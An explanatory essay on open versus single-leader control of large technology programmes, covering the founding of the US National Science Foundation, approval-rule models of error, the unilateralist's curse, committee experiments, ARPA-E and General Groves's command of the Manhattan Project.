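# Open planning bodies and single-leader control in advanced technology programmes

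## Four questions that separate open bodies from single leaders

Governments and companies steer large technology programmes in two main ways. Under single-leader control, one person or executive office makes the final decisions on a programme's goals, money and timing. In an open planning body, several independent parties share the work of setting or reviewing the programme's course, mostly in public. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had a single leader, General Leslie Groves. The engineers who write the internet's technical standards have no one with that authority, and they debate decisions on mailing lists and in meetings that anyone can join. Most programmes fall somewhere in between, and people have argued about the right mix for nuclear weapons, spaceflight, computing and now artificial intelligence.

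One of the clearest versions of the argument took place in Washington between 1945 and 1950. The Second World War had shown what scientists could do with government money, and there was broad support for continuing some of that funding in peacetime. In his signing statement of May 1950, President Harry Truman recalled no "significant disagreement" about the objective, only about the means (Truman Library, 1950). That disagreement took five years to settle because it centred on who would run the new agency.

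### Who should run American science?

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed the government's wartime research office, made the scientists' case in *Science—the Endless Frontier* (1945). He proposed a National Research Foundation under nine unpaid Members. The president would choose them for four-year terms from people who held no other government post and represented no special interest, but would have little further role. The Members would elect their own chairman, set policy, and appoint and supervise the director. They would also fill the committees that ran each division, taking suggestions from the National Academy of Sciences.

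Bush's reason was that research does badly inside an organisation with some other job to do. Operating departments need tangible results soon, and research is speculative, so it loses whenever the two compete. He therefore wanted the foundation only to support science and scientific education, to make commitments of five years or longer, and to leave universities in charge of their own staff and methods. The last of the report's "Five Fundamentals" makes the foundation responsible to the president and Congress, with the usual audits, budgets and reports. But the president would have no say in choosing the director, and this became the main point of dispute.

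Harley Kilgore, a New Deal Democrat from West Virginia who had been introducing science bills in the Senate since 1942, took the other side. *Who Should Decide How to Use Taxpayer Dollars to Fund Scientific Research?* (Mills, 2026) traces Kilgore's plan to his admiration for wartime planning. He wanted federal research to follow national priorities under one director, with an advisory board that had seats for labour, industry, agriculture, small business and education. The Senate Committee on Military Affairs' *National Science Foundation* (1946) describes the version that reached the full Senate that year. The president would appoint an Administrator to run the foundation, with the Senate's consent, and a board of part-time experts would give advice. At least a quarter of the money would go to the states on an equitable geographic basis, social scientists could apply for funding, and the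 public would have free use of the results. The committee wrongly thought that this bill reconciled the scientists with the "experts on public administration".

In 1947 a Republican Congress passed S. 526, a bill much closer to Bush's design, which had cleared the Senate by 79 votes to 8. Truman refused to sign it. In his veto message of 6 August (Truman Library, 1947), he noted that 24 part-time members would hold all the foundation's powers and would have to meet only once a year. They would choose nine members as an executive committee, which had to meet six times a year and would normally appoint the director. Truman objected that this left the director "insulated from the President by two layers of part time boards", although the Constitution makes the president answer for how officials carry out the law. The members would also appoint more than 70 other part-time officials, some of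 whom would exercise real governmental power.

Truman's other main complaint was that the bill's qualifications for membership would ensure that most members worked for institutions that could apply for the foundation's grants. He wrote that this would raise suspicions of favouritism however honest the members were. He thought part-time scientists should advise full-time officers whom the president could hold to account.

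A redraft could have fixed the unwieldiness. The conflict of interest is much harder to avoid, since anyone who knows enough to judge a physics proposal probably works at an institution whose physicists apply for funding. Bush's allies knew this, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, admitted to Congress that spending the money wisely would be difficult, "human nature being what it is". But he drew the opposite conclusion from Truman's. In testimony that Mills quotes, he argued that a board would probably be more impartial than a single administrator, because it is "hard to get at and harder still to push around". Senator Robert Taft also expected a director appointed by the president to come under every kind of political pressure. As Mills points out, both camps feared capture, in which an overseer comes to serve a small interested group instead of the public. They disagreed about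 which structure would resist it better.

The *National Science Foundation Act of 1950* was a compromise that divided authority between a director and a National Science Board of 24 members. The president would appoint them all with the Senate's consent and could remove the director at any time. Board members would serve six-year terms, with a third of the seats coming open every two years. The Board would set policy and could recommend a director but not choose one. In return, the director could not make a final award of a fellowship or research contract until the Board had reviewed and approved it. This veto over grants persuaded Taft, and Truman declared that the new bill had met his objections. It had met those about presidential authority, but the conflict of interest remained. The act's limits on outside posts applied to the director and deputy director, while Board members could keep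 their university jobs and still approve grants.

### What "open" and "centralised" run together

Bush's plan was only partly open, and Kilgore's was only partly centralised. Bush wanted several people to share the decision, but they would be a handful of citizens with a broad understanding of research. Kilgore wanted one administrator, but his plan would have given a wider range of people a seat, a share of the money and the use of the results. The words "open" and "centralised" therefore cover at least four separate questions: how many people make the decision, who has a seat, who gets the money and who can use the results.

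- Who decides? This is the power to settle goals, budget and timing when people disagree. Bush gave it to nine Members and Kilgore to an official under the president.
- Who may see the work? Plans, data, results and failures can each be public or secret. Bush complained that wartime research groups had known little of what other groups were doing. He accepted this as an emergency measure, and wanted a board of scientists and military men to start releasing the secrets.
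- Who may take part? People can take part by proposing ideas, competing for funds, doing the work or sitting on a board. Taking part is not the same as deciding: labour's seat on Kilgore's board carried only the right to advise.
- Who can check or stop it? Someone may be able to refuse the money, withhold an approval, dismiss the leader, or show in public that the thing does not work. The 1950 act spread this power around. The president could remove the director, the Board could block a grant, and Congress could decline to pay.

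The answers differ for each of four well-known programmes: the Manhattan Project; Apollo, which landed Americans on the Moon; the Soviet programme that tried to get there first; and the public contest, held from 1997 to 2000, to choose a new US government encryption standard.

| Programme | Who decides | Who may see the work | Who may take part | Who can check or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One general, under the president and a small committee | Cleared staff, mostly within their own compartment | People and firms that the Army recruited | The president and the secretary of war; almost nobody in Congress knew what the money was for |
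| Apollo | NASA's administrator, for a goal the president set | The public, for the most part | NASA centres and thousands of contractors | Congress, through the yearly budget |
| US encryption contest | One government standards agency | Anyone | Any team in the world with a cipher to submit or an attack to publish | Outside cryptographers, by breaking a candidate; none of them held a formal veto |
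| Soviet Moon programme | Rival chief designers, with shifting support from the Party leadership | Almost nobody outside the programme | State design bureaus | The Party leadership |

The number of people in charge of a programme does not determine who else can see the work, take part or object. Groves and NASA's administrator each had final authority, but Groves worked in secret and NASA launched on live television. The Soviet space programme was as secret as the bomb project but had no single leader. In the encryption contest, one agency chose the winner after inviting anyone in the world to attack the candidates.

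Four hand-picked cases show only that these combinations exist, and some are surely more common and more stable than others. Secrecy in particular constrains the other answers, because outsiders cannot join or check a programme they do not know about.

The power to check is also the hardest of the four to judge from an organisation chart, as the later history of the National Science Board shows. By law the Board still sets the foundation's policies, but according to Mills it came over the decades to act more like an ordinary advisory committee. Congress then stopped requiring Senate consent for Board members, to reduce the number of posts the Senate has to confirm. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, dates that change to 2012 and faults the research community for accepting it without understanding it.

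On 24 April 2026 the White House dismissed all 22 sitting members by email. NPR's *Scientists see Trump's firing of the National Science Board as an attack* (2026) gives the administration's legal reason, the 2021 Supreme Court decision *United States v. Arthrex*. Under that ruling, officials with significant authority need either Senate confirmation or a superior who has it. Jeff Powell, a constitutional scholar at Duke University, told NPR that firing the members does not fix that problem. Mills thinks the administration may have found the argument after the fact. He also thinks the legal flaw is real and that Congress should fix it by restoring Senate confirmation. The seats were still empty when Widder wrote in September.

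Two other checks held. In January 2026, by Widder's account, Congress's appropriations committees rejected a 57 percent cut to the foundation's budget. Zhang's *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit* (2026) reports that the foundation had lacked a confirmed director since April 2025 and that its acting head planned to leave at the end of 2026. Even so, on 18 November a Senate committee declined to vote on the president's nominee, Jim O'Neill. FedScoop's *Senate panel drops vote on Trump's pick to head National Science Foundation* quotes the Republican chairman's doubts about O'Neill's independent judgement. The White House kept O'Neill as its nominee, but it could not fill the post alone. The senators could refuse because the president could not dismiss them, whereas he could dismiss all the Board's members in an afternoon, despite its broad powers on paper.

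### Hamilton's case for one executive

Truman's side of the quarrel rested on an old argument. In *Federalist 70*, Hamilton (1788) defended the new Constitution's choice of a single president over an executive council. He argued that an executive needs energy, which comes from unity because one person shows "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" far more than a group does. An executive must also be safe for a republic, which requires dependence on the people and "a due responsibility". Hamilton thought unity helps here too, because a single officeholder can't shift blame to colleagues as council members can when something goes wrong.

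Hamilton went further and argued that a small group is more dangerous than a lone ruler. In a passage reproduced in the Bill of Rights Institute's *In His Own Words*, he worries that "an artful leader" can bring a few colleagues into a common scheme and then use their combined influence. He thought a single person was easier to watch and would attract suspicion sooner. Conant said nearly the opposite about boards, and the disagreement probably depends on how independent the members are. Members who owe their seats to different people and can be removed only one at a time are hard to pressure, while nine colleagues who chose one another are closer to the group Hamilton had in mind. Hamilton wanted one person to carry out decisions, but the same essay prefers a numerous legislature to debate them, because it is better suited to deliberation and to winning the people's confidence.

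The argument treats secrecy as a virtue, but people can hold a leader responsible only for work they know about. The public learned of the Manhattan Project in August 1945, after the first bomb had fallen on Hiroshima, so public blame did not keep Groves in check during the war. A single leader therefore provides both of Hamilton's benefits only when working in public view, as NASA's did. Even then, blame may not repair the damage. The public knew within days who had emptied the National Science Board, but it was still empty five months later.

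### Polanyi's case against a directing centre

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist turned philosopher, made the best-known case for leaving science without a director in his 1962 essay "The Republic of Science". He imagines a group of helpers trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. Giving each helper a separate pile of pieces achieves little, because few of the pieces in any one pile fit together. The helpers do best when they all work on one puzzle in sight of each other, so that whenever someone places a piece, the others can see what has become possible next. A supervisor who gave every order would make things worse, since the group could then do no more than the supervisor could think of.

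Polanyi argued that science works in the same way. Nobody knows what it will find next, and the clues are scattered among thousands of specialists, each of whom can judge only their own field and the ones bordering on it. The areas they can judge overlap, so a common standard of quality spreads across science without anyone at the top imposing it. The committee that advised Bush on training scientists had reached a related view in 1945. It argued that nobody could identify the future leaders of science in advance, because "unmeasured and unknown factors" decide who they will be. The country should therefore, in its view, support a broad base of talent and keep selecting from it.

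Polanyi's puzzle depends on two of the four answers at once: no one directs the solvers, and all of them can see the board. Researchers who choose their own problems but work in secret are like solvers with separate piles of pieces, which is roughly what Bush disliked about wartime research. Polanyi's argument is also about discovery, where nobody knows which problem will matter. Apollo had a destination and a deadline, so its managers had much more information to guide their orders.

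Truman's veto message contains a good objection to Polanyi, made fifteen years before the essay. The helpers at the puzzle table do not care whose piece goes in next, but scientists do, because the neighbours who judge a proposal are often competing for the same public money, or may need a favour from its author next year. Mills credits Truman's side with seeing early that steady federal funding would turn scientists into one more group making claims on the budget, and notes the present complaint that the system has become insular and averse to risk. Polanyi is still right about knowledge, since a president knows no better than the physicists which experiment will work, and usually knows much less. But that knowledge does not entitle the physicists to decide how much the public should spend on experiments, or to be the only people who check where the money went.

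## How the number of required approvals changes errors

Under the National Science Foundation Act of 1950, a research grant needed approval from both the director and the Board. The politicians who fought over the law cared mostly about who the approvers would be and whom they would answer to. The number of approvals also matters, even when every approver is honest and capable. People who judge projects reject some good ones and accept some bad ones, and a rule that reduces one kind of mistake usually increases the other.

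### Either judge, both judges, or two out of three

Sah and Stiglitz model this trade-off with two judges in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985, journal version 1986). In what they call a polyarchy, either judge can accept a project alone, much as an inventor turned down by one company can take the idea to another. In a hierarchy, the first judge forwards only the projects she likes, and the second must also approve them. Engineers would call the first arrangement parallel and the second serial.

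Suppose that each of two judges approves a given project with probability p, and that they err independently. A hierarchy, which requires both approvals, accepts the project with probability p². A polyarchy, which requires only one, accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The second probability is larger by 2p(1 − p), the chance that the judges disagree. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects than a hierarchy and also more bad ones, however "good" and "bad" are defined.

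Suppose two judges each independently approve a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. If either judge can accept a project alone, it fails only when both reject it. Both reject a good project 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time and a bad one 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of the time, so 96 percent of good projects and 51 percent of bad ones are accepted. If both judges must approve, 0.8² = 64 percent of good projects and 0.3² = 9 percent of bad ones are accepted.

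With a third judge, projects can be approved by majority vote. A project then passes if all three judges approve it or if exactly two do, and there are three ways to pick the two. The probability of passing is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896 for a good project and 0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.216 for a bad one.

The choice between the rules depends on how much is lost from each kind of mistake. If good and bad projects are equally common, and an accepted good project gains 1 while an accepted bad one loses L, the average result per proposal is half the share of good projects accepted, minus L/2 times the share of bad projects accepted.

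| Rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Average result per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 30% | 0.400 − 0.150L |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% | 0.480 − 0.255L |
| Both of two | 64% | 9% | 0.320 − 0.045L |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 21.6% | 0.448 − 0.108L |
| All three | 51.2% | 2.7% | 0.256 − 0.0135L |

Requiring approval from two of three judges produces fewer errors of both kinds than relying on a single judge. Christensen and Knudsen generalised this point in 2010. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) summarises their work as showing that mixed structures can reach combinations of errors that pure hierarchies and polyarchies cannot, but have to consult more people. In the example, two judges in series need 1.55 evaluations per proposal on average, because the first judge rejects 45 percent of proposals. If all three committee members read every proposal,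 each proposal needs 3 evaluations.

"Either of two" and "two of three" do equally well when L is 0.032/0.147, or about 0.22. "Two of three" and "both of two" do equally well when L is 0.128/0.063, or about 2.03. Among these three rules, "either of two" is therefore best if a failure loses less than about a fifth of what a success gains. "Two of three" is best from there up to a loss of about twice the gain, and "both of two" is best above that.

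The second crossover depends on projects that two judges like and a third dislikes. A good project gets that particular split of votes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and a bad one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. Such a project is about twice as likely to be good as bad, so it is worth accepting only if the loss is less than about twice the gain. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) gives the corresponding condition for a committee of any size. By that condition, requiring all three judges to agree also starts to beat requiring both of two to agree when the loss reaches 2.03 times the gain. Requiring both of two to agree is the best strict rule only where no third judge is available.

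The choice of rule depends as much on the mix of proposals as on the loss from a failure. If bad ideas outnumber good ones three to one, every threshold falls by two thirds, and strict rules become best once the loss from a failure reaches about 0.68 of the gain from a success.

### When nobody can undo a failure

Requiring two judges to agree still loses money on average when L exceeds 0.64/0.09, or about 7.1. Few research grants risk a loss near that size, because a failed grant usually loses only the money granted. Releasing an organism into the wild could do far more harm, because nobody can recall it. With these judges, each further required approval multiplies the break-even loss by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, so it is 19 with three approvals and 51 with four. When L is 1,000, breaking even takes eight approvals, and requiring that many would mean rejecting 83 percent of the good projects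 along with nearly all the bad ones.

That is a serious drawback if it applies at every stage of a programme. It makes more sense to be strict only about steps that can't be reversed. When engineers try a new engine on a test stand, the worst outcome may be a wrecked engine, so one approval can be enough, and it may be sensible to fund several rival designs. Launching a crew on top of that engine calls for more approvals. Refusal can be irreversible too, since a government that turns down a good vaccine during an epidemic can't later save the people who died without it. In the model, the choice depends on the size of the loss relative to the gain, and permanence matters for both approval and refusal.

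Sah and Stiglitz also consider judges who adjust their standards to the approval rule instead of keeping them fixed. In a hierarchy, a judge lowers her bar because she knows someone else will check the projects she approves. In a polyarchy, she raises it because she knows that nobody will check them and that someone else has already rejected some of the projects she sees. With these adjustments, a polyarchy no longer necessarily accepts more good projects than a hierarchy. In one special case, where gains and losses are equal and observation errors are spread evenly, Sah and Stiglitz found that a polyarchy earns more whenever good projects are in the minority. With fixed standards, a worse mix of proposals had favoured the hierarchy. Requiring a second signature on a form will probably make the first signer read it less carefully.

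An organisation can also make mistakes in choosing its judges. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz conclude that the quality of managers varies more over time when fewer people hold the power to appoint them. This is partly because a very able person at the centre makes many good appointments.

### Ten people who can each go ahead alone

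These rules apply only where somebody can impose them. Often nobody can, because several governments, laboratories or individuals can each act without asking the others. In effect, they operate under a rule of "any one of n".

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses what happens when any one actor can go ahead without the others' approval. If each of N actors independently has a probability p of mistaking a harmful initiative for a good one, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten actors and p = 0.05, that is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. This can happen even if all of them care only about the common good, because the most optimistic actor decides for everyone.

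The clearest example Bostrom and his co-authors give is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. The case of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, is less clear. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind and told colleagues, which by this account set off the British atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to say whether his disclosure was a mistake.

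The same arithmetic applies in reverse to vetoes. If any of ten members can block a proposal, and each wrongly objects to 5 percent of good ones, they will block about 40 percent of good proposals. The authors give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Many of those vetoes, however, reflect national interests rather than honest misjudgement.

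Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who can act or block alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. They can share their evidence and reasoning first. If they can't communicate, each can ask what the initiative is probably worth given that everyone else has looked at it and held back. In one version of the model, where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a lone actor should go ahead on any estimate above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four.

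*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes the original paper's concession that the historical record does not clearly support its principle. The model suggests one reason. Having many independent actors helps when an initiative is good. If each of ten people has only an even chance of recognising its value, at least one will go ahead 99.9 percent of the time. The curse therefore matters most where a harmful initiative would do great and permanent damage. People who argue that more AI projects mean more chances of disaster have this kind of damage in mind. For ordinary inventions, the benefit of many independent attempts may well outweigh the harm.

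### Why the judges need to make different mistakes

The case for large committees rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that voters choose independently between a right answer and a wrong one, and each is right more than half the time. Then the majority is more reliable than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If eleven judges are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right about 75 percent of the time. Adding voters makes the majority less reliable when each is right less than half the time, so eleven judges who are each right 40 percent of the time reach the right answer by majority only about 25 percent of the time.

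The theorem concerns the typical member of a group, whereas the unilateralist's curse concerns the most extreme one. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to move closer to the truth, while its highest estimate tends to move further above it.

The gain in accuracy that the theorem predicts depends mostly on the judges being independent. Suppose that four times in five all eleven judges follow one common signal, such as the same expert report, which, like each judge, is right 60 percent of the time. The committee is then no better than one judge. The remaining fifth of the time they judge independently and are right 75 percent of the time. Overall they are right 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.75 of the time, or about 63 percent. This is only three percentage points better than one judge, and adding a thousand more judges would not raise it above 68 percent.

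Shared errors do even more damage to the strict rules that irreversible technologies seem to need. If the judges who approve 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones all adopt the same opinion half the time, two judges who must agree accept 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 19.5 percent of bad projects, instead of 9 percent. Further approvals cannot bring that below 15 percent, because half the time the judges act as one and accept 30 percent of bad projects. With independent judges, the break-even loss rose with each extra approval, but here it peaks at about 4, with three approvers, and then declines. Eight approvers who all rely on the same safety analysis therefore provide much less protection than multiplying their individual error rates suggests.

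Independent judgement makes it less likely that a project wrongly goes ahead when every actor must agree, but more likely when any actor can go ahead alone. If ten governments can each act alone and each relies on its own assessment, which is wrong 5 percent of the time, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is about 40 percent. If they all rely on one assessment with the same error rate, the chance is 5 percent.

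Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured shared errors in 174,384 votes by 28 language models acting as judges. The four tasks had known answers, such as whether a computer program was correct or whether the evidence supported a claim. When the researchers put the same question to one model several times, the answers nearly always contained the same mistakes, and taking the majority of three barely helped. Models from different families did better, but their errors still had a correlation of roughly 0.6, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. By the paper's formula, a majority vote of an unlimited number of judges who are each right 80 percent of the time, with errors correlated at 0.6, would still get 14 percent of cases wrong, compared with 20 percent for one judge alone.

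The same data give some support for setting the number of required approvals according to the stakes. Li and Hai estimated each model's error rates on half of the test items, used them to choose how many approvals to require, and tested that choice on the other half. Choosing the threshold by the relative seriousness of the two kinds of error, while assuming that errors were independent, cut the average loss by about 13 percent compared with simple majority. Also accounting for shared errors increased the reduction to about 16 percent. The study covered four benchmark tasks and one set of models. Language models also learn from much the same text, which may make them more alike than a group of people would be. But a committee whose members all trained in the same discipline could have a milder version of the same problem.

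### Groups and individuals in the laboratory

Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, thought after serving on its interest-rate committee that committees were slow to act. He and John Morgan tested this idea in two experiments, each with 20 sessions of five students, and reported the results in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2000), which became a journal article in 2005.

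In one experiment, a computer drew balls from an electronic urn that began half blue and half red. At a random point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70:30 in favour of one colour, and the students had to guess which. They started each round with 40 points, earned 60 more for a correct guess and lost one for every draw they took after the change. They also lost points for guessing before the change. Each student played 30 rounds alone, and each group of five played 60 rounds around a single computer, half of them under majority rule and half under unanimity.

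Groups averaged 86.8 points, against 83.7 for the same people playing alone. They named the right colour 89.3 percent of the time, compared with 84.3 percent for individuals. Groups waited 6.6 draws after the change and individuals waited 6.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the second experiment, students set interest rates in a simulated economy, trying to keep unemployment near 5 percent and inflation near 2 percent after a hidden shock to demand. Groups scored 88.3 and individuals 85.3. Groups made their first move in the wrong direction 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 15.7 percent for individuals. Groups were again no slower, but Blinder and Morgan measured time in pieces of information rather than minutes. They were quite sure that groups had taken longer by the clock in the urn game. The extra time hardly matters for setting interest rates, but it might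 for a programme racing a rival.

The gains were much smaller than Condorcet's theorem would predict. Five independent judges who are each right 84.3 percent of the time should reach about 97 percent by majority vote, but the groups in the urn game reached 89.3 percent. The theorem doesn't really apply, because everyone in a group watched the same draws, so members could pool their reasoning but had no separate evidence to contribute. Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot repeated the interest-rate game with students at the London School of Economics. In *Committees versus individuals*, they attribute part of the improvement to committees cancelling out individual members' bad decisions, and the rest to members learning from one another.

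In the interest-rate game, groups did almost equally well under majority rule (88.0 points) and unanimity (88.6 points). Blinder and Morgan report that in the urn game, once three or four students agreed, the remaining one or two nearly always went along. One student said her group had unanimously decided to use majority vote. The unanimity rule therefore did not produce five separate judgements. The difference between 64 and 89.6 percent in the worked example appears only if people judge separately and keep their view when others disagree.

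### What a designated leader added

Every real interest-rate committee has a chair, so Blinder and Morgan next tested whether a leader helps. *Leadership in Groups* (2008) used the same simulated economy with 252 Berkeley students, in 42 sessions and in groups of four or eight. In 22 of the sessions, the student with the best solo score became the leader, who reported the group's decisions to the experimenter, broke ties and earned double points.

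Groups beat individuals again, by 86.6 to 81.1. After adjusting for members' ability, groups of eight scored 1.3 points higher than groups of four, which is close to what chance could produce. Having a leader made no detectable difference. After the same adjustment, groups with leaders scored 0.16 points lower than groups without, a gap several times smaller than the margin of uncertainty. The leaders' solo scores were on average 10.8 points above those of their groups, but the members' average skill predicted a group's score better than the leader's skill did.

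Blinder and Morgan cautioned that this was a weak form of leadership, and said they would not recommend sending an army platoon out without a commanding officer. Their leaders could not overrule a majority, and ties were rare. The leaders were not chosen for their ability to persuade or organise people. The students shared one goal, faced no crises and had only about 90 minutes together, which gave a leader little time to earn anyone's trust.

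The experiments also leave out conditions that matter a great deal in a technology programme. The students learned their scores at once, whereas the people who approve a reactor design may wait a decade to find out whether they were right. A wrong guess lost only a few points, so the experiments can't show how people behave when a failure is permanent. Nobody stood to gain from a wrong answer, so capture could not occur. The individuals had to play in silence, whereas real leaders have advisers, as General Groves did. A fair comparison would be between a committee and one person who can consult the same people and then decide alone, but neither experiment tested this.

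### Managers who overruled the reviewers

*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examines ARPA-E, a US agency that funds risky energy research. Outside experts score each proposal from 1 to 5 on several criteria. A programme director, usually a technical specialist on a three-year term, then recommends which proposals to fund and is free to ignore the scores. A project also formally needs the approval of the head of the agency, but staff told the researchers that the head nearly always follows the recommendation, so in practice a project mostly needs one approval inside the agency instead of two.

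The researchers examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31 percent. For each programme, they worked out which proposals would have won if the agency had funded the same number in order of average review score. Of 165 finished projects, which received $393 million in total, 55 percent would have missed that cut. Directors still paid attention to the reviewers, and each extra point in the average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points. If directors had ignored the scores, the share below the cut would have been closer to 69 percent.

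The directors seemed to want each proposal to have a champion among its reviewers. Among proposals with the same average score, they tended to choose those on which the reviewers disagreed. A high score from one reviewer improved a proposal's chances, and a low score from another did little harm. Proposals that reviewers called "creative" also did better. This is close to an approval rule that requires one enthusiastic reviewer, followed by a check from the director. It is also roughly the rule that the approval model recommends for this kind of work, because a failure lost little beyond the project's cost, which averaged about $2.4 million, while the agency existed to find the rare idea that would transform the energy system.

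The projects that directors funded despite low scores did about as well as the others on publications, patents and signs of commercial interest. This is modest evidence for individual discretion. Most of the data stop at the end of 2015, too early to tell whether a technology is transformational, and the researchers call their measures "highly imperfect". Nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals that the directors passed over would have produced. Kearney also discloses that he invests with a firm that backs some of the companies ARPA-E funded.

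A director who can overrule reviewers to support a creative idea could also overrule them to favour a friend. ARPA-E had two safeguards against this. Directors served short terms and could not expect to make a career at the agency. When a director had a conflict of interest over a proposal, another director handled the review and managed the project if it won.

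## What one leader with full authority adds, and where it fails

ARPA-E's programme directors could overrule their reviewers on projects that averaged $2.4 million. General Leslie Groves had much the same freedom over the American atomic bomb effort, which spent about $2.2 billion. People who argue for putting one person in charge of a new technology usually cite Groves first and James Webb, who ran NASA for most of the Apollo years, second. Both men had a presidential mandate to reach a definite goal, a claim on money and materials that other agencies had to respect, direct access to the White House, and the power to settle disputes. The bomb effort lacked most of these for its first three years, so that period gives some idea of what they added.

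### From the Uranium Committee to Groves

In October 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. According to the Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project* (2010), the government's first payment for the work was $6,000, in February 1940. University scientists did most of the research over the next year, largely with money from private foundations. Early in 1941 Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who built the first cyclotron, began campaigning to speed up the work. Vannevar Bush, whose new defence research committee had taken over Briggs's group the previous summer, thought Lawrence had a point.

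Nobody could tell Bush whether a bomb would be ready in time to matter. He asked the National Academy of Sciences for two successive reviews. Both panels, reporting in May and July 1941, wanted the research to continue, but neither could promise a weapon soon. Meanwhile Roosevelt had made Bush director of a stronger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which reported directly to the president. On 9 October Bush briefed Roosevelt in person, who told him to find out as quickly as possible whether a bomb was feasible and what it would cost, but not to start production without asking again.

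The American atomic bomb programme received its mandate two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, which removed most of the remaining doubts about money. By spring 1942, according to the official history, the programme had "a clear goal, plenty of money, but too little time". But nobody had the authority to settle disputes. Vannevar Bush had arranged for the Army to build the factories, and the Army gave the job to Colonel James Marshall. Marshall put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once, and neither side could overrule the other.

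On 17 September the Army replaced him with Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days Groves had acted to buy the Tennessee site and had gone to Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, to demand higher priority for scarce materials. Nelson resisted. According to Y-12, the plant later built on the site, Groves had already written the letter for Nelson to sign and said he would go to Roosevelt if Nelson refused. *Groves takes command*, an anniversary article from Los Alamos, says he threatened to tell the president that the project would have to be cancelled. Both accounts call the threat a bluff. It was credible because Roosevelt had written to Bush in March that time was "very much of the essence".

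Groves won narrower authority over priorities than the story suggests. According to *General Priorities Program*, a volume of the project's internal record, the project's standing rating was AA-3 from July 1942, on a par with other war construction so as not to attract attention. It did not reach AA-1 until July 1944. However, the project could assign the top rating, AAA, to particular orders when it could justify doing so, which let it speed up delivery of a critical pump without giving every load of cement the same priority.

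Groves also worked under a Military Policy Committee, which, according to a wartime report at the National Security Archive, had general charge of developing and making the bomb and of plans for its use. Its members were Bush (with James Conant as his alternate), an admiral, an Army general and Groves, who had "executive charge" of the work. Accounts differ on whether Bush or Groves pushed hardest for the committee, but it suited them both. Bush wanted scientists to have a voice in decisions, and Groves now answered to a few people instead of having to consult several agencies.

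The change from Marshall to Groves is the closest thing in this history to a controlled comparison. The president, goal, scientists and budget stayed the same, but decisions that had waited all summer took two days. Marshall had formally held much the same post, though, so some of the difference must come from temperament and some from the new committee, not just from the form of control.

Groves settled disputes more by setting deadlines than by choosing the answers himself. In October 1942 he found the physicists at Chicago still arguing over how to cool a reactor that would make plutonium, an artificial element that could replace uranium in a bomb. He gave them a week to decide, telling them that even a wrong decision was better than none and that they should pursue more than one design if none stood out. They produced a compromise. Although he had full authority, he spent the next two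 months taking the choice of production methods first to the Military Policy Committee, then to a committee of the scientists, and then to a review group led by Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer from MIT. On 1 December he told the chemical company DuPont to begin designing the plutonium works, a day before Enrico Fermi's experimental reactor in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

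A commander may know little about the work he controls. In those weeks, Groves and the scientists' committee discovered that Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory, was building Fermi's reactor under a university sports stand in the middle of the city without telling either of them. Groves spent several days satisfying himself that the experiment posed little danger, then let it go ahead.

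### Four routes to the same material

Groves did not start the Manhattan Project's most admired practice, which was to pursue several technical routes at the same time. On 23 May 1942, four months before his appointment, Conant and the section leaders under Bush recommended pushing all four known ways of making bomb material towards production. Three of them separated the rare form of uranium, uranium-235, from the common one by forcing a gas through a fine barrier (gaseous diffusion), spinning it (the centrifuge), or bending a beam of charged atoms with magnets. The fourth made plutonium in a reactor. The leaders could not pick a front-runner, and Conant had warned Bush that dropping any method might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

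Trying several routes at once raises the chance that at least one works in time. If each route has a probability q of working in time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n routes works is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The same formula applies to the unilateralist's curse, except that here everyone wants the one success. If q is 0.3, a single route works 30 percent of the time, two give 51 percent, three give 66 percent and four give 76 percent. A fifth would add only another 7 points. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that RAND Corporation economists found in the 1950s that extra routes add little beyond the third or fourth.

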